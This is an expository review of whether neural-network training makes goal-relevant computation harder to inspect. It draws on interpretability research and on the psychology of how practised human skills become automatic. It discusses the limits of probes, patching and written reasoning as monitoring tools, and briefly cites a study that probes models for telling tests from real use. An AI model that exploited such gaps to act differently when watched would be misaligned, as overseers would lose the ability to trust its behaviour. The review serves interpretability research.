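# Whether training moves goal-relevant computation in neural networks into forms that are harder to inspect

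## The question and how it is measured

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, scoring the results and changing the weights a little each time to improve the score. The finished network may classify images, play chess or answer questions, but training produces no description of how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to supply one by examining the network's internal activity.

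Most of this research looks at networks that have finished training. Kendiukhov's (2025) *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* surveys a smaller body of work that follows internal mechanisms as they form. That work raises the possibility that the computation behind a network's decisions moves during training into forms that are harder to inspect, roughly as a person who practices a skill stops reasoning through it and often can no longer say how it works. If so, a finished network could be harder to examine than the same network was halfway through training.

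This loose statement of the hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence. The location claim is that features relevant to a decision become available at earlier layers as training goes on. The compression claim is that the network comes to use fewer steps or fewer components for the same computation. The inspectability claim is that people can learn less than before from the tools for inspecting a model, such as probes, circuit analysis and the model's written reasoning. Only the inspectability claim is worrying in itself. The other two are not necessarily evidence for it, because a feature that becomes readable several layers sooner may well be easier to find.

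### Layers, features and probes

A network processes its input in successive stages called layers, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. In most modern networks, a layer adds to what it receives instead of replacing it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced this design, in which a block of layers with input x computes a function F(x) and outputs y = F(x) + x. Because of the "+ x", called the residual connection, something computed at the third layer can still be present, largely unchanged, at the thirtieth. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune et al., 2024) reported this in an image classifier. Simple features such as colour travelled along the residual path with little modification, while complex ones such as whiskers built up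 gradually over many blocks. So a feature rarely has a single location, and a claim about where a feature is has to specify whether it refers to the first layer where the feature is readable or the layer where it is most readable.

The word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and circuit components among its uses. Here a feature is a direction or pattern in internal activity that corresponds to some property of the input or the task. A "sky" feature, for instance, might be a weighted sum of one layer's activations that is large for pictures containing sky and small for others.

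The usual tool for finding features is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They took the activations h at one layer of a trained network and fitted a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the correct label from them. Fitting the probe changes only W and b, not the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe after the first residual block misclassified 94% of validation images. The error fell almost steadily across later blocks, reaching 31% after the last one.

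This cannot be because the later layers have more information. Each layer is computed only from the one before it, so it carries no more information about the input than that layer does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. Layers put information into a form that is easier to use, and a linear probe measures how easy it is to use in that form.

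The result therefore depends on the kind of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid, told it to walk to a goal square, and tried to reconstruct the map from its activations. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a small non-linear probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. Anyone using only the linear probe would have concluded that most of the map was missing. Similarly, a probe score that falls during training could mean that the information has gone or that it has only changed form.

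### Readable information and used information

A high probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe is meant to detect. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or later layers may not use the property. Finding out requires a causal test, in which researchers change the network's internal activity and observe whether its behaviour changes.

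In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied one such test, removal, to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Before removal, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five points. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy.

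Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a sharper gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses. They trained two-layer transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. Nesting depth could be read from the activations, but deleting the direction that encoded it did not affect accuracy in the harder variants of the task. They also tested attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

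However, further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions do help compute where attention should go. "Readable but unused" may often mean only that the network does not need the information in the place and form where the probe found it. These models are also tiny, but the same kind of gap appears in the much larger Qwen3 14B. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions encoding a thing's category were often reasonably readable but only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

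The other common causal test is activation patching. In Kendiukhov's example, a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and a researcher saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corresponding sentence about the Colosseum, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component has a causal role in the answer.

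Patching is also the main way to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for most of the network's performance on one task. The circuit's apparent size depends on how one patches. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". It consists of the representations of the two words, one attention head and one neuron in the next layer. Breaking any of these in a working run breaks the behaviour, so all are necessary. Restoring them one at a time in a broken run repairs the behaviour only for the neuron. A study that used the first test on an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one moment in its training) and the second on a late one would report compression even if the circuit had not changed.

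The choice of what to preserve matters at least as much. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026) split the activity of seven language models into components and tested how many they had to keep. They needed 73% of the components to reproduce the activity approximately, but only 6.6% to keep the models' predictions nearly unchanged. Either percentage could be used to measure how compressed a computation is, although they differ by a factor of eleven.

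### How the claims come apart

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest part of their processing to inspect, although it does not always reflect what drives the answer. Suppose Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A model asked for her total time might write 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

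In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied models that learn to reason without this text. Instead of writing each step, these models produce an internal vector and use it as the next input. Someone reading the output for Carmen's problem would find only the answer, but when Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted the vectors into the words they most resembled, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. On arithmetic problems that the models got right, the researchers could recover a complete correct solution in up to 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes a simple linear map that reconstructs written steps from such vectors.

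This is decent evidence that the claims are separable, but it comes from easy conditions. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with a billion parameters), their training used written solutions, and the main search looked for solutions already known to be correct. A second method, which needed no known solution, worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answers with the hidden steps removed, so anything legible in those steps would have explained very little. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that a readable pattern in a hidden step counts as an explanation only once someone has measured its effect on behaviour.

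Compression can make a network easier to inspect. In the bracket-matching networks, the decision at each closing bracket depends on a single attention link, which is a large part of why Sharma and colleagues could find the mechanism.

A mechanism can also seem to become harder to inspect when it has only moved to different layers. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) traces how the language model OLMo-2-7B keeps track of facts by the order in which a text mentions them. At layer 16, the ceiling on a causal test of this mechanism was 55.9% after 416 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. It then fell to between 24.3% and 35.9% for much of the remaining training, and recovered to 61.8% in the released model. The layers at which the mechanism operated were shifting, but a researcher who watched only layer 16 would have thought it was fading.

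### What makes information goal-relevant

The hypothesis matters most for information about what a system is trying to bring about, so "goal-relevant" must mean more than "useful for the task". Information is goal-relevant if changing it changes which outcome the system brings about. Information about the input alone does not qualify, even if a probe can read it clearly.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese that, during training, always lay near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) were active at the cheese's position. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activity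 in those channels with activity from a different maze, the network's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases if the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, was often enough to send the network towards the matching part of the maze. The cheese channels are therefore goal-relevant in the strict sense, but they don't fully explain the network's behaviour, since moving the actual cheese steered it better than any edit did.

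The evidence from the grid-walking language model meets this standard less clearly. Probes identified the goal square with high recall, but when Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the probed positions, the model's moves did not change. Patching had an effect only when it covered every layer at once, at certain other positions.

Most studies that follow networks through training track what they learn about facts, grammar, objects and textures in images, or whatever helps to predict the next word, none of which is much like a goal. Assuming that goals would behave the same way is an extrapolation, with little direct evidence so far.

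### Three time scales

"Earlier" can mean earlier in training, in the layers of one forward pass, or in the tokens of one answer. Only change over training bears directly on the hypothesis, but findings about layers or tokens can sound like support for it.

Alain and Bengio's falling error rates compare the layers of one finished network, so they don't show whether features moved to earlier layers, to later layers, or not at all during training. Changes across the tokens of an answer are even easier to mistake for effects of training. Arghal and colleagues could recover about 75% of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it wrote out its reasoning and 60% afterwards, while the next move became easier to recover (from 41.5% to 66.5%). These changes happened within a single answer, with the weights fixed, so they don't show that training made knowledge of the goal harder to read.

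To study training, researchers compare checkpoints, ideally at every layer. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, did this for a small image model and mapped the results by layer and epoch (one pass through the training data). They define migration as a change in the layer where a feature is most detectable during training, and count only shifts of more than one layer. Most of the migration they found was towards earlier layers, and most happened early in training. A different image model in *The Confusion is Real* (2026) only partly fits this pattern, because its early layers became better at separating the classes and then got worse. Checkpoints can also reveal structure that is hard to see in the finished network. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features through seven points in the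 training of two small language models. In the smaller model, 64% of the features active at the end belonged to a hierarchy that had grown from a few early features.

Differences between model sizes can also be mistaken for changes during training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) measured where in a model a probe best distinguishes a test from real use. That point was 98% of the way through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 30% of the way through the 27-billion-parameter one. Because these are separate networks, each measured once, the comparison cannot show whether the signal moved in either one during training.

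## How practised human skills become automatic and hard to report

The comparison between trained networks and practised people starts from the observation that beginners talk themselves through a task and experts mostly don't. The psychologist Paul Fitts developed this into a three-stage account of skill learning in 1964, which became standard through his 1967 textbook with Michael Posner. In the cognitive stage, the learner works from instructions and often rehearses them in words. In the associative stage, errors and self-talk gradually disappear. In the autonomous stage, performance keeps getting faster, often for as long as practice continues.

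### Compiling facts into rules

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) proposed a mechanism for these stages, which Fitts had described but not explained. Anderson's theory separates declarative knowledge, which consists of facts a person can recall and state, from procedural knowledge, which consists of rules of the form "IF this is the goal and these conditions hold, THEN do that". A beginner has only facts about the new skill, plus general-purpose rules for looking up facts and working out what to do with them. This is flexible but slow, and the facts have to stay in working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) while the general rules use them. With practice, the facts turn into rules specific to the task, a process Anderson calls knowledge compilation.

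Compilation consists of two operations. Composition merges rules that repeatedly follow one another into a single rule with the same overall effect. Proceduralization writes the facts a rule needs into the rule itself, so the person no longer has to retrieve them from memory. Anderson's example is dialling a friend's telephone number, 432-2815.

| Stage | Rule | What the person has to keep in mind |
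|---|---|---|
| Before practice | IF the goal is to dial a number, THEN dial its first digit. IF you have just dialled one digit, THEN dial the digit that follows it in the number. | The number and the last digit dialled |
| After composition | IF the goal is to dial a number, THEN dial its first digit and then its second. | The number |
| After proceduralization | IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3. | The goal |
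| After more of both | IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815. | The goal |

A beginner dialling Mary's number keeps several intermediate results in mind, such as "4 comes first", "I have just dialled 4" and "3 comes after 4". Composition removes "I have just dialled 4", because no separate rule has to check it any more. Proceduralization removes "4 comes first" and "3 comes after 4", because the digits are now part of the action. By the end, the person no longer has the digits in mind while dialling and can report only the goal and the result. The final rule is also much narrower, because it works only for Mary's number, while the original rules worked for any number.

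However, in Anderson's theory, compiling a fact does not erase it, even though the skill no longer needs to retrieve the fact. Some people can dial a phone number they can no longer recite, but he attributes this to ordinary forgetting after they stop using the fact. The old rules also remain alongside the new ones.

Anderson's evidence includes the remarks of a student who thought aloud while learning to prove triangles congruent. The first time the student needed the side-angle-side postulate, he recited it, paused repeatedly, and matched each side and angle to the diagram separately. After four more problems, he began "Right off the top of my head" and named the postulate almost at once. Anderson infers that the student no longer brought the postulate into working memory. This is plausible, but the evidence is only that the student stopped saying the steps aloud. A researcher has much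 the same kind of evidence when a language model stops writing out a step.

Compiled rules can also skip checks that a person could make when following a procedure one step at a time, such as whether pulling a lever is safe today. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins, students who had solved a series of geometry problems using congruent triangles tended to use the same method on a problem with a much simpler proof. About half a dozen problems are enough to produce this effect, whereas the effects that Anderson attributes to proceduralization take hundreds of trials, so he suggests that composition is faster.

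### Practice has to be consistent

Practice does not automate every task. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, had people memorize up to four characters and then watch for them in a rapid series of 20 displays. Under consistent mapping, targets never appeared as distractors on other trials, while under varied mapping, characters switched between the two roles. People did almost equally well with consistent mapping however many characters they had to remember or look at, but with varied mapping the task stayed hard, and each extra character made it harder. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people compared characters one at a time under varied mapping, while under consistent mapping the targets had come to attract attention by themselves.

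These first experiments had a confound, because the consistent condition used digits as targets and letters as distractors, categories the participants already knew. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new participants on consonants only, with targets from one half of the alphabet and distractors from the other. Over 1,500 trials, the detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. All four participants said they rehearsed the targets with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing any rehearsal.

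Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Detection fell below the level of complete beginners. Participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time. Knowing the new rule did not change their trained response. When that automatic response stopped working, they went back to rehearsing, so they were again using steps they could report.

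### Stored answers instead of compiled rules

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains automaticity by memory retrieval rather than compilation. Children first add by counting. Each time a child works out 8 + 5, they store another record of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, these records race against one another and against counting, and the child gives whichever answer arrives first. With enough records, the child nearly always answers from memory.

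Logan simulated this race with a procedure that took 350 to 450 milliseconds on average and memories that took 400 or 500. Averaged over all settings, the procedure finished first in 21% of the races after 16 encounters with an item and 16% after 32. The number of memories grew during the simulation, while the procedure and the speed of each memory stayed the same.

If Logan is right, an expert has no steps to report because he or she recalls the answer from memory instead of working it out. The old procedure stays intact rather than changing into a hidden form, and adults can still add by counting.

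Both theories have to explain the power law of practice. In a great many tasks, from rolling cigars to proving theorems, the time T that a person needs falls with the number of practice trials N roughly as

T = a + b × N^(−c)

where a is the fastest time the person could ever reach, b is how much slower than that a beginner is, and c is the rate of learning. Anderson gives an example from people learning to read inverted text, with T = 14.85 × N^(−0.44) minutes per page. The first page takes almost 15 minutes, the tenth about 5.4 and the hundredth about 2. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by roughly a quarter, so the hundredth page teaches much less than the second.

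Compilation does not obviously produce this power-law curve. If every trial merged neighbouring rules, the number of steps would shrink by a constant fraction per trial, and the time people take would fall exponentially. Anderson gets a power law by also assuming that merged rules need more working memory, whose capacity grows only slowly with practice, and that each rule gains strength with use but loses some of it to forgetting.

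In Logan's theory, the curve follows from the race between memories. If retrieval times are exponentially distributed with an average of 800 milliseconds, the fastest of N memories takes 800/N milliseconds on average, or 400 with two memories and 100 with eight. This is a power law with c = 1, and other distributions give other exponents. The theory also predicts that the spread of a person's response times should shrink with the same exponent as the average, which Anderson's theory does not predict.

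Direct tests have given each theory partial support. In 1997, Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they had switched completely from calculation to memory, and they improved only on the problems they had practised. That fits Logan's general idea, but the power law held only for calculation and memory retrieval separately. It failed for both the average and the spread of response times across the whole course of practice, which Rickard counts as evidence against a race between calculation and memory. Compiled rules, by contrast, should work in one direction only, from condition to action. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes such a case. People who practised either working out what a piece of code does or writing code for a given result were much better at the task they had practised, although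 a later study found some transfer between the two.

*Practice reshapes the geometry and dynamics of task-tailored representations* notes that theories of automaticity still differ over what practice changes, even though they predict the same pattern of improvement. Researchers therefore can't tell from an improvement curve whether a learner has compiled a procedure or memorized the answers, and there is no reason to expect such curves to be more informative about networks.

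### What people can report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements, practised or not. In one of their studies, shoppers chose what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as those who had taken part. They concluded that people explain their own behaviour mainly from general theories about cause and effect.

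The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks, because each shopper chose only once and the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers. A shopper who noticed every thought she had might still have missed the effect.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what the experimenter asks and when. People can report fairly accurately what is currently in their working memory, so thinking aloud during a task gives good evidence of their thinking. If the experimenter asks afterwards, or asks why, people have to fill gaps by inference, which is how many of Nisbett and Wilson's cases arose. Ericsson and Simon also held that practice takes intermediate results out of working memory, so an expert's report should be less detailed than a beginner's but no less accurate.

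In golf experiments published in 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers how one putts in general, and then what they remembered of the putt they had just made. The experts gave fuller general descriptions than the novices but sparser accounts of their own last putt. When the experts used an oddly bent and weighted putter, they remembered much more. This suggests that they could still remember a putt, but with a familiar club they were probably not attending to the steps.

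Beilock and Carr also trained 54 novices to putt well. Scientific American reported that one group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting second task, and a third was filmed practising after being told that a golf professional would review the recording. Pressure later made the first two groups putt worse, but not the third, which had got used to being watched. Beilock and Carr take this to mean that pressure makes people attend to the steps of a skill that runs better without attention. Pressure did not hurt people who had practised a kind of arithmetic with letters, Beilock and Carr's example of a skill that practice had not proceduralized. If this is right, asking experts to describe each step as they go can change how they perform the skill.

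### The rule people know and the link they use

These studies leave open whether people still use a rule that they have practised thousands of times and can still state. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, tested this in two experiments totalling about 633,000 trials. In one, 29 students sorted striped discs into categories A and B. The stripes varied in width and tilt, but only tilt mattered. Discs with shallow stripes belonged in A and those with steep stripes in B. The students learned this from feedback and then kept practising, for 8,400 trials each.

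On the last day, 15 students saw new discs whose stripes had new widths but familiar tilts, while the other 14 saw new discs with familiar widths but new, more extreme tilts. The old rule sorted both sets perfectly, and the extreme tilts were objectively easier to sort. Kovacs and Ashby applied two standard tests of automaticity. A second task that occupies working memory should not interfere with an automatic response, but swapping the response buttons should.

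Responses to the new widths were automatic by both tests. With the new tilts, accuracy stayed high, but the second task slowed responses by more than 100 milliseconds. The students could still apply the rule, but apparently they had to think about it again. They seem to have automated a link between the particular tilts they had practised and a button press.

Slower responses alone would be weak evidence for this conclusion, since an earlier study reported similar slowing in responses it described as automatic. The other experiment makes the conclusion more convincing. Over 20 sessions, 31 students alternated between two rules based on stripe width, so that half of the discs belonged to one category on most days and to the other every third day. If the students were applying an abstract rule, they should have classified these discs as easily as the rest. Instead, they were slower and less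 accurate on them throughout. Roeder and Ashby had found no such interference in an earlier experiment and concluded that the rule itself becomes automatic. However, their two rules depended on different properties of the discs, so the practised links would not have competed.

Kovacs and Ashby explain the results with a model of two routes through the brain. At first the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, applies the rule and triggers the response. Each time it does, the connections strengthen between the visual cortex and the premotor cortex, which helps select movements. Eventually this direct route triggers the response first. The prefrontal route stays active, but its signal arrives too late to trigger the response, and the person can still easily recall the rule. A student who explained that shallow stripes mean A would be describing her behaviour correctly,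 even though she no longer used the rule to choose her responses.

Brain recordings over weeks of practice are consistent with this. In *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization*, Cox, Scholl and colleagues (2025) had people sort morphed pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories for more than 30,000 trials over five to ten weeks. They recorded the location and timing of brain activity after about four hours of practice and again after about 16 more. At first, visual areas distinguished the cars by shape, and sorting them relied on the prefrontal cortex, which researchers call a "frontal bottleneck" because it can handle only about one task at a time. After the additional practice, the visual areas distinguished the cars by category. According to Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills*, category-related activity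 appeared within 200 milliseconds.

Activity in these visual areas also became less closely linked to activity in the prefrontal cortex and more closely linked to activity in motor areas. The more the link to the prefrontal cortex weakened, the better people became at sorting cars while doing something else. This correlation, from a study with 11 participants according to ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how*, is not enough to support Lehigh University's suggestion that the rewiring itself makes multitasking possible. The change in the visual areas is more persuasive, because Cox and colleagues measured the same people twice. It is also the closest human counterpart to the location claim, since category information appeared at an earlier stage of processing than before.

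It is much less clear that the category became harder to inspect. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026) describes practised behaviour as moving into circuits less accessible to conscious thought. But a researcher with a scanner could now find the category in an area that had previously distinguished only shapes. *Emergence of categorical representations in parietal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2025) likewise found that a practised category was easier to decode than a new one from the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain. Practice may therefore make a process easier for researchers to detect in brain activity even as it becomes harder for the person to describe.

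### What carries over to networks

If Shiffrin and Schneider's results in humans carry over to neural networks, training should automate whatever stays constant throughout it. A network that always pursues the same target could learn to go straight from familiar cues to actions, while one that gets a new target in every episode has to keep reading what the target is. Animal researchers test for a similar change by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal still works for it.

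Kovacs and Ashby's results suggest that such a change would not show on familiar inputs. Their students sorted the practised discs as the rule required, and the difference appeared only with new values of the relevant property. A probe might not reveal the change either, because the rule would remain decodable as long as the old route stayed active. If Logan's theory is the better guide, the network has stored answers to particular problems. It should then fail on unseen problems of the same kind, and researchers won't find a compressed version of the old procedure.

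The analogy is weaker for reports. People describe their thoughts through a system that is at least partly separate from the thinking itself, and practice can make a skill inaccessible to that system. A network has no such system by default. An image classifier, for example, cannot describe its own computation before or after training, so training cannot take that ability away.

A language model's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to a person's verbal report, but it is both working memory and report, because the model reads its own earlier text when it produces the next word. If a step disappears from the text, the model may have stopped computing it or may now compute it internally. The same weights also produce the reasoning and the answer, and training can change how the reasoning reads without changing how the model gets the answer.

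Networks and people also face different pressures to take a shorter route. In Kovacs and Ashby's model, the direct route takes over because it is faster. A standard network runs through all its layers even if the answer is available at the fifth, so finishing early saves no time. Features might still move to earlier layers for other reasons, such as a later step needing them as input, but human practice doesn't show that they will. Written reasoning is closer to the human case, since every extra word takes time and developers can reward a model for using fewer words. It is also unclear whether a network would keep its old route, as people seem to, because further training changes the same weights and may overwrite it.

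The largest difference between a skilled person and a trained network is how closely researchers can examine them. When psychologists call a skill inaccessible, they usually mean that the person can't describe it, and brain scans give only a coarse view of what the person leaves out. A researcher with a network's weights can record or patch any activation, run the same input repeatedly and compare earlier checkpoints with later ones. Nobody can do this with a golfer's brain, or go back to examine it as it was when the golfer was first learning to putt.

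## Whether important features in image classifiers move to earlier layers

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence for the location claim. Fel and colleagues first reported this evidence in 2024, as an unexpected result of a study on how much computation different features need. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and it reached 78.9% accuracy on the validation images. During training, the features that contributed most to its decisions became readable at earlier layers.

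### Measuring how early a feature is available

Fel and colleagues took their features from the penultimate layer, whose 2,048 channels feed directly into the class scores. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, so they used dictionary learning, which describes a layer's activations as a sum of patterns from a much larger set. They extracted 10,000 patterns, ten for each class, and defined a feature's value in an image as the amount of its pattern in the sum. Replacing the original activations with these sums left more than 99% of the network's predictions unchanged, so the features capture nearly everything that the last step uses.

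Importance is easy to measure at this layer because the network computes a class score by multiplying each of the layer's features by a fixed weight and adding the results. If a "whiskers" feature has a value of 2 in a photograph and a weight of 0.5 for the class "tabby cat", it adds 1 to the tabby cat score. A feature's importance is the average absolute value of its contribution.

Availability is harder to measure. Standard information theory doesn't help much, because it ignores how difficult information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore introduced V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract:

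I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Here z is the value to predict and x is the decoder's input. H_V(z) is the uncertainty that remains about z when the best decoder in V predicts it without x, and H_V(z | x) is the uncertainty that remains when the decoder can use x. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

Fel and colleagues chose linear probes as the decoders and assumed that their errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1/2. Uncertainty is then just the average squared error plus a constant, and the formula reduces to

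I_V = Var(z) × R²

where Var(z) is the variance of the feature's value across images and R² is the fraction of that variance the probe explains. For a feature with variance 1, a probe with an average squared error of 0.3 recovers 0.7 units of information. The variances were typically around 1, so V-information here is close to R².

The complexity score K averages this over the network's n layers and subtracts the result from 1:

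K = 1 − (1/n) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

where I₁ is the information that a probe recovers from the first layer about the feature's final value, and so on. A feature that is readable from the start has a K near 0, and one that becomes readable only at the end has a K near 1. One sentence in the paper states this backwards, describing a high score as a sign that the feature is readily accessible, but the formula and the appendix are clear.

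Suppose a network has five layers, and probes recover the following amounts of information about one feature at two points in training. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Later, if the feature moves two layers earlier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
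| Later, if it only becomes partly readable sooner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the probe does as well at layer 3 as it used to at layer 5, so K falls from 0.66 to 0.32. In the third row, K falls by the same amount, although the feature still isn't fully readable before layer 5. K therefore measures how available a feature is across the whole network, and a lower K does not necessarily mean that the network finishes computing the feature sooner.

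### What happened to the important features

In the trained network, the features with the lowest K included sky, sea and, less predictably, watermarks. Features for people or human body parts had intermediate K, although ImageNet has no "human" class. Features for insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex.

To find out when each feature developed, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe on the penultimate layer of each epoch's checkpoint could recover the feature's final value. More complex features tended to become available later in training. The correlation was nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in when features appear.

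Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch and computed K for each. Average K rose quickly and then levelled off, but K fell among the most important 1% of features as training went on. After the first epoch, important features were no simpler than others, but by the last epoch the network relied mainly on simple ones. They call this process sedimentation, because the important features seem to settle near the input, where later layers can build on them.

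The trained network still needed many complex features, although a small group of heavily used features had become simpler. When the researchers removed features from the network, starting with the most complex, its accuracy fell noticeably, even though most of the removed features contributed little individually.

### The comparison with Levin search

Fel and colleagues compare sedimentation to Levin search, a method from theoretical computer science for finding a program that produces a given output. The method favours programs that are both short and fast. More exactly, it looks for the program P that minimizes

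length of P + log(running time of P)

The search starts with the shortest programs and adds longer ones as it goes. In each round, it runs every program so far for one more step, and it stops when one produces the output. In a neural network, the layers needed to compute a feature are a bit like a program, so a feature available at layer 3 has a shorter program than one available at layer 12. On this view, training is a search for shorter programs for the features that matter most.

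Levin search is only partly comparable to sedimentation. It tries simple programs first, which resembles the finding that simple features appear earlier in training. But it stops when a program works, so it never has a long working program to shorten. Sedimentation is more like a programmer rewriting slow code that already works.

It is also unclear why training would favour short programs, since a ResNet runs all its layers on every image, but there is some independent evidence that it does. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a network's effective depth, which is the first layer where assigning each training image to the class with the nearest average activation classifies nearly all of them correctly. Once networks had enough layers, adding more left their effective depth about the same. Effective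 depth increased when they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, which makes the task harder. Training therefore seems to separate the classes in fewer layers when the data allow it. But Galanti and colleagues looked at whole classes and mostly compared one trained network with another, so their results are only weak evidence of whether any particular feature moves during training.

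### Whether anything moved

The main weakness in the evidence for sedimentation is that Fel and colleagues did not track individual features across epochs. They extracted features separately at each epoch, so the 100 most important at epoch 5 may be largely different from the 100 most important at epoch 90. For example, a network might rely on a complicated fur detector early in training and later rely more on a simple grass detector that was available at an early layer all along. The average K of the important features would then fall, even though no feature had moved.

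How common a feature is could also explain the result. Importance is an average over many images, so a feature that is active in half of them will usually count as more important than one with the same weight that is active in a hundredth of them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this may contribute to sedimentation. Common features might also develop differently from rare ones. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that classifiers learn to distinguish broad categories, such as animals and artefacts, before specific classes. Their explanation is that related classes share features, so the neurons that detect those features are active more often and learn faster.

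If frequency determines which features move earlier, the finding may not extend to the information that most concerns people who inspect AI systems. A feature that is decisive in rare situations but otherwise inactive would have low average importance and get little training, so there would be no particular reason to expect it to move.

K also relies on linear probes, so it misses features that a layer represents in a form these probes cannot decode. Fel and colleagues assume that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to decode, but say this is clearly false early in training. K is therefore too high in the early epochs, and part of its later fall may occur because information already present in a layer becomes easier to decode linearly.

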